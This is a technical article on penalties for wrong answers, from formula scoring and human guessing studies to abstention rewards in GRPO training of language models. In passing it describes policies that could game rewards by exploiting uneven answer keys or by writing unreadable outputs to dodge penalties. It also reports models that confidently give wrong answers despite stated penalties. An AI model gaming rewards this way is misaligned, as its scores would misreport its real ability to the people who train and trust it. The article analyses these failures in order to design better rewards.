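This is the formula score on a different scale, so it ranks examinees in the same order. The two rules also produce identical advantages in GRPO, which standardizes rewards within each group.

### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*λ*. Someone whose answer has a probability *p* of being right expects *p* − *λ*(1 − *p*) from giving it. That is above zero only if

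$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A designer can also work backwards. To make answering pay only above a confidence of *t*, the penalty must be *t*/(1 − *t*). On four-option items, this gives:

| Penalty *λ* | Answering pays above | Blind guess earns | Guess between two options earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 0 | +0.33 |
| 1/2 | 33% | −0.13 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.50 | 0 |
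| 3 | 75% | −2.00 | −1.00 |

Massengill and Shuford (1966), in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, worked out the best strategies for six scoring procedures in this way.

With the classical penalty, *λ* = 1/(*n* − 1), the threshold is exactly 1/*n*, so a blind guess doesn't change the expected score. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, conclude that answering is always at least as good as omitting for anyone who wants the highest expected score. They argue that the penalty must be larger than 1/(*n* − 1) to discourage guessing.

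Partial knowledge makes answering strictly better. An examinee who correctly rules out *j* options and guesses among the rest expects

$$\frac{j}{(n-1)(n-j)}$$

points under the classical penalty. On the Moon item, ruling out one wrong option makes a guess worth 0.11 points, and ruling out two makes it worth 0.33. Frary gives the example of an examinee who can eliminate one option on each of 15 four-option items. Five guesses succeed and ten fail on average, for a gain of 1⅔ points.

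For years, test instructions told examinees not to guess. The psychometrician Frederick Davis objected in 1967 that people who ignored this advice would outscore equally able people who followed it. Frary reports that most later instructions told examinees to skip an item only if they could not rule out any option.

Rewarding elimination is useful if the elimination rests on knowledge, but a policy can also gain the 0.11 points by ruling out obvious filler, such as option D on the Moon item. A fixed penalty is also a crude measure of partial knowledge, since it only separates answers worth giving from those that aren't. Rules that let test-takers state their confidence can make finer distinctions.

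### The penalty for a predictable key

The classical penalty assumes that blind guesses succeed 1/*n* of the time. If B is the correct answer to 30% of a set of four-option items, a policy that always answers B earns

$$0.30 - \frac{0.70}{3} \approx 0.067$$

points per item. Let *m* be the highest hit rate that any strategy can reach without using the question's content. Such a strategy earns *m* − *λ*(1 − *m*) on average, so abstaining beats it only if

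$$\lambda > \frac{m}{1-m}$$

At exactly that value the strategy breaks even. The table applies the formula to four-option items, including some of the uneven keys described earlier:

| Strategy | Hit rate *m* | Earns under the classical penalty | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random letter | 25% | 0 | 0.33 |
| Always B, correct on 30% of items | 30% | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Strike out one filler option, then guess | 33% | 0.11 | 0.50 |
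| Always B, three-quarters of answers in the middle | 37.5% | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Always A on questions by Llama-3.1-8B | 47.9% | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| One letter on history questions by Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | 0.73 | 4.00 |

A hit rate averaged over all items can be too low for setting the penalty, because a policy that may abstain can choose which items to guess on. Suppose B is correct on 40% of the biology items and 20% of an equal number of physics items. The overall hit rate is 30%, which gives a penalty of 0.43. But a policy that answers B in biology and abstains in physics would earn 0.14 points per biology item. The penalty has to exceed 0.67 for this policy to lose points. In general, *m* must be the highest hit rate on any group of items that the policy can recognize.

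Raising the penalty also discourages answers based on partial knowledge. With a penalty of 4, someone who correctly rules out two of four options and guesses between the other two loses 1.5 points on average. If the answer key is uneven, it is therefore better to balance it than to raise the penalty. Clues in the wording are harder to remove, so a somewhat larger penalty may be justified for them despite this drawback.

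### Lord's defense and his critics

The know-or-guess assumption is false for most examinees, and defenders of formula scoring knew it. In *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring* (1974), the psychometrician Frederic Lord called it "usually totally implausible". He defended the rule by assuming instead that examinees omit only items on which they would otherwise have guessed completely at random, as *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring* (1988) explains. Under this assumption, they can have any amount of partial knowledge about the other items.

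Under this assumption, the benefit comes from removing luck. The student who knows 60 of 100 four-option items and omits the other 40 gets a formula score of exactly 60. If the student guesses on those 40, the score still averages 60 but has a standard deviation of about 3.7 points, so two equally knowledgeable students who both guess could easily end up five points apart.

In *Formula Scoring and Validity*, Lord (1962) calculated how much dropping the correction for guessing would weaken the correlation between test scores and whatever the test is meant to predict. The drop in correlation was generally small, but the loss was not necessarily small when expressed as the number of items one could cut from the test for the same effect.

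Andrà and Magnano (2011), in *Multiple-choice math tests*, reply that if Lord is right about behavior, formula scoring is pointless. Their algebra shows that the expected formula score is just a rescaled version of the expected number-right score:

$$E(S) = \frac{n}{n-1}\,E(R) - \frac{N}{n-1}$$

where *E*(*R*) is what the examinee would average by answering everything. The equation is correct, and Frary gives it too, but it concerns averages. Lord's case rests on the luck around those averages, which the equation leaves out.

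Their other, stronger objection is that many examinees don't follow the best strategy. Someone who lacks confidence may omit an item even after finding the right answer, so formula scoring measures boldness as well as knowledge. Andrà and Magnano also argue that comparing and eliminating options is part of what a multiple-choice test measures, so treating it as cheating makes little sense.

They doubt that blind guessing is always common enough to need a remedy. They fitted statistical models to responses from University of Turin entrance tests that had no penalty for wrong answers. For one set of 86 mathematics items, assuming that even the weakest students had a 25% chance of success lowered the estimated reliability from 0.954 to 0.944. For 150 items on Italian vocabulary and grammar, the same assumption raised it from 0.957 to 0.979. Students apparently guessed when they had to remember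 a fact, but much less when they could calculate. Wrong options in mathematics often match common errors, so a student who makes such an error finds the resulting answer among the options and has no need to guess. They call these results preliminary.

Researchers can test Lord's assumption directly by having examinees go back and answer the items they omitted. If the examinees do no better than chance, the omissions were harmless. Cross and Frary found in 1977 that examinees did better than chance, and Rowley and Traub reported similar data. Angoff and Schrader, using large samples, concluded in 1984 that there was no reason to expect better-than-chance results. In 1986, Albanese reanalyzed their data and found better-than-chance results in one phase of the study.

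Frary found that formula scoring had no consistent advantage or disadvantage in practice, and that its effects on reliability and validity were mostly minimal. He recommends considering it only when many examinees cannot eliminate even one option on many items, as on very difficult tests or ones with severe time limits. Bar-Hillel and colleagues go further and call the penalty irrational, saying that other solutions dominate it.

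### How large should the penalty be?

The classical penalty only makes a blind guess break even on average, and some researchers have looked for the penalty that makes scores most accurate. Espinosa and Gardeazabal (2010), in *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests*, simulated students who differ in knowledge and willingness to take risks, and who decide whether to answer each question. A higher penalty reduces the error from lucky guesses but also lowers the scores of cautious students relative to bold ones with the same knowledge.

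In their simulations, the distortion was small compared with the error the penalty prevented, so the best penalty was "relatively high". This held for both all-or-nothing and partial knowledge, when risk aversion was related to knowledge, and when the test had a pass mark. They also found that items should vary widely in difficulty, with an average close to the students' average knowledge.

The result depends on how the model represents students. *Empirical Option Weights for Multiple-Choice Items* notes that researchers using similar models have sometimes reached opposite conclusions about the best penalty. It seems safest to treat the result as a reason not to assume that the smallest effective penalty is best, but not as support for any particular penalty.

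### How people respond to penalties

*Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (Baldiga, 2012) reports the most detailed experiment on omissions. Baldiga gave 406 people 20 four-option history questions from practice tests for American college admission, and let them skip as many as they liked. Some participants lost nothing for an error and others lost a quarter of a point. Even with this penalty, which was smaller than the classical one, a blind guess gained 1/16 of a point on average, so skipping never raised the expected score.

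All but one participant answered every question when there was no penalty. With a penalty, men skipped an average of 1.57 questions and women 2.84. When Baldiga presented the questions as a real admission test, both groups skipped fewer, but women still skipped about twice as many as men.

She then measured the possible causes. The participants answered all 20 questions again without being able to skip, which showed what they knew. They also stated how accurate a robot would have to be before they would let it answer for them, which showed how confident they were. She measured their attitude to risk using gambles with the same payoffs as the questions.

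Men and women with the same knowledge were about equally confident. Women were more risk-averse, but the published version of *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* reports that this explains less than half of the gap in skipped questions. Among people with the same knowledge, confidence and attitude to risk, women were still about a third more likely than men to skip a given question.

Each skipped question lowered a participant's score by nearly a quarter of a point, which implies that participants would have answered about 40% of the skipped questions correctly. That is well above chance and counts against Lord's assumption for this group. Women scored nearly half a point, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, lower than men with the same knowledge.

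Field studies disagree about whether such differences matter much:

- Baldiga cites an analysis by Tannenbaum of the mathematics SAT in fall 2001, which attributed up to 40% of the gender gap in scores to skipping.
- In *Evidence of gender bias in True-False-Abstain medical examinations*, women abstained 3% more often than men and gave 3% fewer correct answers, with no significant difference in wrong ones. But these figures come from 15 examinations chosen because they had large gender gaps.
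- Akyol, Key and Krishna (2022), in *Hit or Miss?*, studied the Turkish university entrance examination. Women and high-ability students were significantly more averse to risk, but the effect on scores was small, while the penalty made scores considerably more accurate.
- Funk and Perrone (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, randomly varied which questions carried penalties in a final examination for more than 500 Spanish economics students. Women outscored men on both parts, and by more on the part with penalties.

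The Spanish experiment is the strongest evidence that a penalty does not have to put women at a disadvantage overall. Risk aversion changed which questions the students answered, but not their total scores.

Rewarding blank answers does not avoid gender differences in guessing. Iriberri and Rey-Biel, in *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, examined about 10,000 mathematics tests in which wrong answers earned 0, and blanks earned 0 on half the questions and 1 point on the other half. Girls left more questions blank than boys, and the gap widened when blanks earned a point. Díez-Rituerto, Gardeazabal and colleagues, in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess Revisited*, found a more varied pattern among highly trained professionals taking a high-stakes examination.

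Rewarding omissions and penalizing errors can also produce different behavior, even when the amounts are set so that both rules rank the same answer sheets identically. Espinosa Alejos and Gardeazabal show in *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* that the rules are equivalent only for people who are indifferent to risk. Their later field experiment, *Do students behave rationally in multiple-choice tests?* (2013), separated the effect of risk from that of wording and attributed the differences in behavior to risk aversion. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* instead found that the wording itself mattered, but its participants only said how certain they would need to be to answer in hypothetical tests.

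### Why the SAT dropped its penalty

The SAT deducted a quarter point for each wrong answer, as described in The Texas Tribune's *College Board Announces Major SAT Changes* (2014), until the test was redesigned in 2016. The College Board, which runs the test, announced in March 2014 that it would give points only for correct answers, and encouraged students to choose the best answer to every question. It called the new rule "simpler" and "more transparent". Education Week (2014) described the change as an attempt to remove some of the strategy from test-taking.

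The new rule makes the best strategy easy to explain, so scores should depend less on boldness and coaching, but it also adds luck to every student's score. The announcement did not claim that the penalty had been set wrongly or that the new scores would be more accurate.

Some people skip questions even when wrong answers carry no penalty. Andrà and Magnano cite figures from the Graduate Record Examinations, an American test for admission to graduate school, shortly after it switched to number-right scoring. In 1984, only 44% of examinees answered every question, and about 3,000 omitted at least 20. Baldiga also describes a study by Ben-Shakhar and Sinai of high school students in Jerusalem, in which girls skipped more questions than boys even when errors carried no penalty and everyone was instructed to guess.

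### What applies to a trained policy

The objections about timidity and misunderstood instructions concern human psychology, so the SAT's reasons for dropping its penalty do not carry over to training a policy. Training changes a policy according to the rewards it receives, whether or not it understands the rule or dislikes losing points. Methods that raise the average reward treat a guaranteed 0 the same as an even chance of +1 or −1.

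Frary points out that an examinee who wrongly rules out the correct option will lose points by following the advice to guess among the others, while a timid examinee with the same false belief skips the question and loses nothing. This seems unfair in an examination, but it is useful in training because a policy that confidently gives a common misconception earns less than one that abstains, whereas both earn 0 under number-right scoring.

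Frary notes that an unusually lucky examinee does just as well, relative to others, with formula scoring as without it. Similarly, a policy's lucky guess still earns a full point and a positive advantage. The classical penalty only makes the updates toward and away from blind guessing cancel on average, so training does not systematically discourage a policy that already guesses from guessing. With a slightly larger penalty, the average update discourages blind guessing.

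GRPO creates another problem that human tests do not have. Suppose a policy cannot tell which items in a set it gets right. It abstains half the time on each item and otherwise always gives the same answer to that item. These answers are correct for 60% of the items. The designer sets a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, so that answering should raise the expected reward only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be correct.

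When the policy's answer to an item is correct, the group contains rewards of 1 and 0. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives advantages of +1 for answering and −1 for abstaining. When the answer is wrong, the rewards are −3 and 0, and the advantages are −1 for answering and +1 for abstaining, so they no longer depend on the size of the penalty. Since the policy is right on more items than it is wrong, training pushes it to answer more often, even though answering loses 0.6 points on average. In such a set, the threshold is 50% whatever the penalty. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation restores the intended threshold of *λ*/(1 + *λ*).

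A large penalty can stop a weak policy from learning. If a policy is right 40% of the time and cannot tell which answers are right, a penalty of 1 gives its answers an average reward of −0.2, so training favors abstaining on every question. Once the policy does that, every reward in a group is 0 and learning stops. With the classical penalty of a third of a point, the same answers average +0.2, and the policy keeps answering. A designer who wants a high threshold could begin with a small penalty and raise it as the policy improves.

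## Do language models respond to penalties for wrong answers?

A penalty can change a policy's behavior only if the policy has an alternative to answering. Many multiple-choice training sets offer none, because the grading program counts every output as right or wrong. Formula scoring then trains the policy exactly as plain accuracy does.

### When the penalty cancels out

Let *c* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a penalty of *λ* for errors, the reward is

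$$r = c - \lambda(1-c) = (1+\lambda)\,c - \lambda$$

The penalty multiplies the accuracy reward by 1 + *λ* and lowers it by *λ*. The average of a GRPO group changes in the same way, and the standard deviation grows by the same factor. The advantage is therefore

$$\frac{(1+\lambda)c_i - \lambda - \left[(1+\lambda)\bar{c} - \lambda\right]}{(1+\lambda)\,\text{std}(c)} = \frac{c_i - \bar{c}}{\text{std}(c)}$$

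and *λ* has dropped out. In the earlier example with two right answers out of eight, the advantages stay at +1.73 and −0.58 whether an error costs nothing, a third of a point or 100 points.

Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, keeps the factor 1 + *λ*. When every item has the same penalty, the factor acts like a higher learning rate. When the penalty depends on the number of options, the factor also changes how much weight each item gets. Under the classical penalty, the factor for an item with *n* options is *n*/(*n* − 1), which is 2 for two options and 1.11 for ten. Formula scoring without abstention would give extra weight to yes-or-no questions, where blind guesses succeed most often.

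Format rewards bring *λ* back, though not in a useful way. Suppose well-formed outputs earn a bonus *b*, and malformed ones count as wrong. With *f* equal to 1 for a well-formed output and 0 otherwise, the total is

$$(1+\lambda)\,c - \lambda + b f = (1+\lambda)\left(c + \frac{b}{1+\lambda}\,f\right) - \lambda$$

After GRPO's normalization, raising the penalty has the same effect as shrinking the format bonus. A penalty of 3 cuts the bonus to a quarter of its effective size. If malformed outputs instead earn a fixed −1, as in the medical training described earlier, any penalty above 1 makes a malformed output score higher than a wrong answer. The policy could then learn to abstain by writing unreadable answers.

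Permitting abstention is also not enough if the policy never tries it. A policy that abstains once in 1,000 answers produces an abstention in 0.8% of groups of eight, and in all other groups the penalty cancels. One abstention is enough to change this. The table gives the advantages in a group with two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention:

| Penalty *λ* | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
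|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1/3 | +1.70 | −0.67 | −0.07 |
| 1 | +1.60 | −0.73 | +0.44 |
| 3 | +1.46 | −0.76 | +0.90 |

Before adding a penalty, a designer should therefore count how often the policy abstains when the prompt allows it.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

If models followed a scoring rule stated in the prompt, a designer would not need to change the training reward. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models state falsehoods partly because training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. In a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they reported that only one of ten popular evaluations gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. The multiple-choice sets MMLU-Pro and GPQA had no "I don't know" option.

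SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions without answer options, illustrates the problem. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it would average −0.56 points per question and GPT-5-mini −0.05.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule next to each question. Under their rule, abstaining earns a fraction *t* of a point and an error earns nothing, which is equivalent to penalizing errors by *t*/(1 − *t*). They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, and all four abstained more as *t* rose. Stating a penalty of 1 also raised every model's score under that penalty, with GPT-5's going from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining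 on every question.

Models have responded less to penalties on multiple-choice items. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 a fifth option, "I don't know", and told them to maximize their expected reward. The prompts stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 for a wrong answer, or no penalty in the control condition. On 1,273 medical questions from MedQA, no model chose "I don't know" in any of about 70,000 answers, though their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. With a penalty of 100, even a model that is wrong 6% of the time averages about −5 points per question.

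Some models did respond to penalties on GPQA, whose science questions are much harder. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% without a penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-Chat's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. On grade-school mathematics problems, which have no answer options, abstention stayed close to zero. In one response, DeepSeek-V3 described a problem as ambiguous, mentioned the 5-point penalty for an error, and wrote "I don't know" as the safest reply, but then gave a wrong number.

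### A reply format moves models more than a threshold

A model that abstains often may still be ignoring the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, distinguished frequent abstention from a response to the penalty by varying the stated threshold and the wording of the prompt independently. The main experiment tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short-answer questions.

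At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions. Adding a one-line instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although under the rule models should abstain more as the threshold rises.

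Abstention was already at 93% at the lowest threshold, so it had little room to rise. But four other models with 7 to 14 billion parameters abstained on only 38% to 66% of the questions in this format, and the higher threshold raised their rates by at most 3.4 points. Without the extra line, the models also made decisions that were inconsistent with any fixed belief on an average of 13.5% of the questions, such as declining at one threshold and answering at a stricter one.

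Moon also gave the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. They did somewhat better, averaging 0.182, when the prompt referred to an unspecified quiz question instead of giving the actual question and answer. Including an answer in the prompt seems to make the comparison harder.

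The 91% figure may not carry over to multiple-choice items, which always show possible answers and which Moon used only to measure confidence. But Moon describes an earlier study by Wu and colleagues that did test stated penalties on such items. Frontier models abstained more as the penalty grew, but less than the scoring rule called for, and they chose better when the decision to answer was a separate step.

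The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but the correct penalty is 3, as Moon points out.

### Items with no right answer

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) tested whether models abstain when every option is wrong. They took ten-option mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, deleted the correct option, and removed questions where another option might be acceptable, which left 1,118. A right answer would have earned 4 points, a wrong answer lost 1, and abstaining earned 0. They told models in the prompt to abstain if no option was valid.

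They then looked only at items that a model had answered correctly in every run with the full list, so ignorance could not explain a wrong choice. Qwen3-8B still picked a wrong option on 8.6% of these items, GPT-5 on 10.2%, Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4% and GPT-4.1-nano on 45.5%. The Qwen figure is less reliable because about a quarter of that model's responses were unusable. On a smaller set covering many subjects, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option 42.2% of the time.

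Changing the penalty to half a point or 2 points moved these rates by at most 1.5 percentage points. This is only limited evidence that models ignore penalties, because the same choice can be reasonable at each penalty. A model that detects that every option is wrong should abstain whatever the penalty, while one that is unsure of its own calculation can reasonably answer, since a right answer earns 4 points. Even with a penalty of 2, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining if the chance of being right is above 33%.

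Telling the models that all options might be wrong mattered more. When the prompt stated the scoring rule but left this out, Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate rose from 9.1% to 31.2% and GPT-4.1-nano's from 45.5% to 75.7%. The models apparently answered as if one of the options had to be right, as one is in nearly every multiple-choice test.

### Building the penalty into training

Training can make models respond to penalties where prompting does not. Mohamadi and colleagues trained models with a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. A right answer earns +1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −*λ*, which gives the usual confidence threshold for answering, *λ*/(1 + *λ*). They used Dr. GRPO, which does not distort this threshold. A malformed output earns −1.5*λ*, so it always scores below a wrong answer.

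They trained a separate model for each penalty. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model got right, got wrong or declined. MATH consists of competition problems without answer options, and the models trained on it had 4 billion parameters. MedMCQA consists of four-option medical questions, to which they added "I don't know" as a fifth option, and the models trained on it had 1.7 billion parameters.

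| Penalty *λ* | MATH right | MATH wrong | MATH abstained | MedMCQA right | MedMCQA wrong | MedMCQA abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 31.9 | 21.9 | 46.2 |
| 2 | 85.8 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 15.9 | 5.2 | 78.9 |
| 5 | 81.8 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 6.3 | 0.9 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | – | – | 99.6 |

On MATH, training with a penalty of 1 removed nearly half of the errors and lowered the share of right answers by less than one percentage point. Raising the penalty to 10 cut wrong answers to 2.8%, but the model declined to answer a third of the problems. The model trained without a penalty could solve 75% of those problems.

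The medical model knew less, so it lost more accuracy by abstaining. If the unpenalized model either knew an answer or guessed blindly among four options, its score of 50.1% would mean that it knew about 33% of the answers. Answering only those questions would give 33% right and none wrong. The model trained with a penalty of 1 got 31.9% right but 21.9% wrong, so many of its answers must have rested on partial knowledge or misplaced confidence.

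The model penalized 1 point per wrong answer declined about 2,000 of the 4,183 test questions at least half of the time. The unpenalized model got 37.6% of those questions right, which is better than chance. At that accuracy, answering would lose an average of 0.25 points per question under a penalty of 1, but would gain 0.17 under formula scoring, the classical penalty of a third of a point. A penalty of 1 therefore suppresses informed guesses that formula scoring would reward.

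None of these models was trained with the classical penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues describe concurrent work by Jha and colleagues, who kept the penalty at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining on MedMCQA and MATH. The settings in that work correspond to values of *λ* from 0.03 to 1.86, a range that includes the classical value.

The learned tendency to abstain carried over to MedQA, whose questions are typically about ten times as long. With a penalty of 2, the model answered 26% of the questions and got 73% of those right, while the unpenalized model got 52.5% right on the full set. The prompts contained the scoring rule, but the training produced the effect. Before penalty training, raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 changed the same model's abstention rate on MedMCQA from 6.6% to 5.9%.

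### One model for every penalty

Training a separate model for each penalty takes a lot of compute, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on MATH with a penalty drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five values, did slightly better.

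The average matters because a policy that ignores the stated number receives, over many questions, the reward

$$P(\text{right}) - \bar{\lambda}\,P(\text{wrong})$$

where $\bar{\lambda}$ is the average penalty. Learning one level of caution that suits this average is simpler than learning a different level for each prompt. The random penalties then act mostly as noise in the reward.

Supervised training has not clearly solved this either. Moon trained an OLMo model on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 30%, which was not in the training data, it answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50%. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share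 it answered at the 75% threshold from 5% to 93%.

### Why a weak policy stops answering

In the first experiments on Reinforced Hesitation, a small model solved logic puzzles in which some characters always lie. With a penalty of 1, 2 or 5 for wrong answers, its errors fell from about 15% to below 2%. With a penalty of 10, it declined to answer 97% of even the easy puzzles after 80 training steps, but only 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining every puzzle, according to the paper's main text, though an appendix mentions only reduced coverage.

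Declining everything is sometimes close to the best available policy. With a penalty of 10, answering a medical question raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 91%, and no medical model was right on more than 87% of the questions it chose to answer. On the puzzles, however, training with a penalty of 20 failed to find a much better policy. The model trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle under a penalty of 20, compared with 0 for declining everything.

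Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this happens. Suppose a policy answers an item with probability *a*, and its answers are right with probability *q*. If a parameter *v* controls *a* through the usual logistic function, the push on *v* from the reward is

$$a(1-a)\left[(1+\lambda)\,q - \lambda\right]$$

If the penalty is 3 and the policy is right 90% of the time on half of the training items and 20% on the rest, the bracket is +0.6 for the first half and −2.2 for the second. If each item had its own *v*, the policy would learn to answer the first half and decline the second. But a language model uses the same parameters for all items, and the average of the bracket is −0.8, so the model can become less likely to answer any item before it learns to tell the two halves apart.

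Once the model rarely answers, the factor *a*(1 − *a*) is close to zero and learning nearly stops. The gradient is about 250 times smaller at an answer rate of one in 1,000 than at one in two. The usual safeguard against drifting too far from the original model also fails, because its gradient is multiplied by the same factor.

Che and colleagues observed the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on short-answer questions. They tracked 500 questions that it could answer with at least 94% accuracy. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would try to answer them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When they removed the reward signal from the harder questions in the training set, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, and began answering again only after more than 6,000 steps.

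As a policy collapses into not answering, its average reward rises from a negative number toward zero, which can look like progress in the training log. To detect the collapse, a designer has to track the share of items answered and the number of right answers alongside the reward.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can move the threshold to 50% here too. When a group contains one answer and the rest are abstentions, that answer's advantage has the same size regardless of the penalty. With the classical penalty on four-option items, training then discourages informed guesses that would raise the expected score.

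### Avoiding the collapse

Che and colleagues show that a policy collapses into never answering only if answering every question would lose points on average. The classical penalty therefore protects any policy that does better than blind guessing, but only if the developer leaves out the division by the standard deviation. With that division, a policy that is right on 40% of four-option questions could gradually stop answering even under this penalty.

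A designer who wants a larger penalty can raise accuracy first. Mohamadi and colleagues first trained their medical models for 30 steps with a penalty for malformed outputs but none for wrong answers. This raised accuracy from 32.9% to 48.0%, mostly because the model learned to finish within the length limit. At 48% accuracy, answering every question has a positive expected reward for penalties up to 0.92. The puzzle model skipped this initial training, and at first about 90% of its responses to hard puzzles ran over the limit, which earned a lower reward than a wrong answer.

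Some common adjustments do not help. Developers often discard groups in which every answer earns the same reward and sample new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this leaves the average update per sampled answer unchanged, so it cannot stop the collapse. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model does little at ordinary settings. If that model answers 88% of the time, the standard penalty for drifting to complete silence is only about 0.02 points at a typical weight of 0.01. Measuring the drift in the opposite direction would make this penalty infinite, but that is a theoretical result that they did not test on a language model.

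One proposed remedy is to require an answer to every training question, train the model to state its confidence, and apply the confidence threshold only after training.

Other projects have rewarded abstention without a collapse. TruthRL, by Wei and colleagues, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. According to Che and colleagues, it probably avoids collapse because answering scores above zero on average on its training data, and because GRPO's distortion has no effect at a penalty of 1. Answering does not score above zero on all data, and they cite a 2025 knowledge benchmark on which at least 33 public models scored below zero with a penalty of 1.

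Abstain-R1, by Zhai and colleagues, rewards models for abstaining on questions that can't be answered from the given information and for explaining what is missing. Kim and Jung's method of deleting the correct option could turn any multiple-choice set into unanswerable questions, although they used it only for testing.

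## Can partial knowledge be rewarded without paying for guesses?

A student who hesitates between A and C on the Moon item and a student who picks at random may both write C, and the examiner can't tell them apart from the letter alone. Under several older schemes, the test-taker gives more than a letter, such as a probability for each option or a list of options to rule out. Some of these schemes reward a blind guesser more than plain accuracy does.

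### Scoring stated probabilities

Suppose the test-taker gives every option a probability instead of choosing one. A rule for scoring such reports is proper if a test-taker who wants the highest expected score can do no better than report their real beliefs. The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It measures the squared distance between the reported probabilities and the truth. On a scale where a uniform report earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 1, the score on an item with *n* options is

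$$S = 1 - \frac{n}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the reported probability of option *i*, and $o_i$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A student who gives options A to D of the Moon item probabilities of 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 and 0 earns 0.65 points. If the student swapped the probabilities for A and C, the score would be −0.15.

Certainty in a wrong answer costs 5/3 of a point. A policy that picks one of four letters at random and reports it with certainty therefore averages

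$$\frac{1}{4}\times 1 - \frac{3}{4}\times\frac{5}{3} = -1$$

A policy that admits its ignorance by giving each option 0.25 earns exactly 0 on every item.

The proof that honesty is optimal is short. If the test-taker believes that option *i* is correct with probability $b_i$, the expected squared distance is

$$\sum_i (r_i - b_i)^2 + 1 - \sum_i b_i^2$$

The report affects only the first sum, which is zero when every $r_i$ equals $b_i$ and positive otherwise.

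Testing researchers took up this idea in the 1960s. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published *Methods for discriminating levels of partial knowledge concerning a test item* in 1965. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (1966), Shuford, Albert and Massengill worked out which rules make honest reports optimal.

Under the Brier score, an honest report on a four-option item averages 0.11 points if the student can rule out one option and 0.33 if they can rule out two. Formula scoring gives the same averages, but a student who guesses between two remaining options gets either 1 or −1/3. Under the Brier score, that student is certain to get 0.33 by assigning each of the two a probability of one half. In GRPO, a policy that makes the same honest report eight times gets eight equal rewards, so the update has no lucky guess to reinforce.

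Guessing can still earn a little when the answer key is uneven. If B is correct on 30% of the items and the other letters are equally common, reporting those shares as probabilities earns 0.004 points per item, while always answering B under formula scoring earns 0.067. When one letter is favored and the others are equally common, the Brier reward is the square of the formula-scoring reward, so small imbalances earn almost nothing but large ones still matter. If one letter were correct 80% of the time, the Brier reward would be 0.54.

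### Confidence levels, elimination and second tries

Confidence-based marking, which *Check The Scoreboard* takes from Gardner-Medwin's work on examinations, replaces the probabilities with three confidence levels. The test-taker picks one option and a level. A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 points, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected scores at the three levels are *p*, 4*p* − 2 and 9*p* − 6. The low level is best when *p* is below 67%, the middle level from 67% to 80%, and the high level above that. A blind guesser does best at the low level, averaging 0.25 of a possible 3 points, and would lose 3.75 points on average at the high level.

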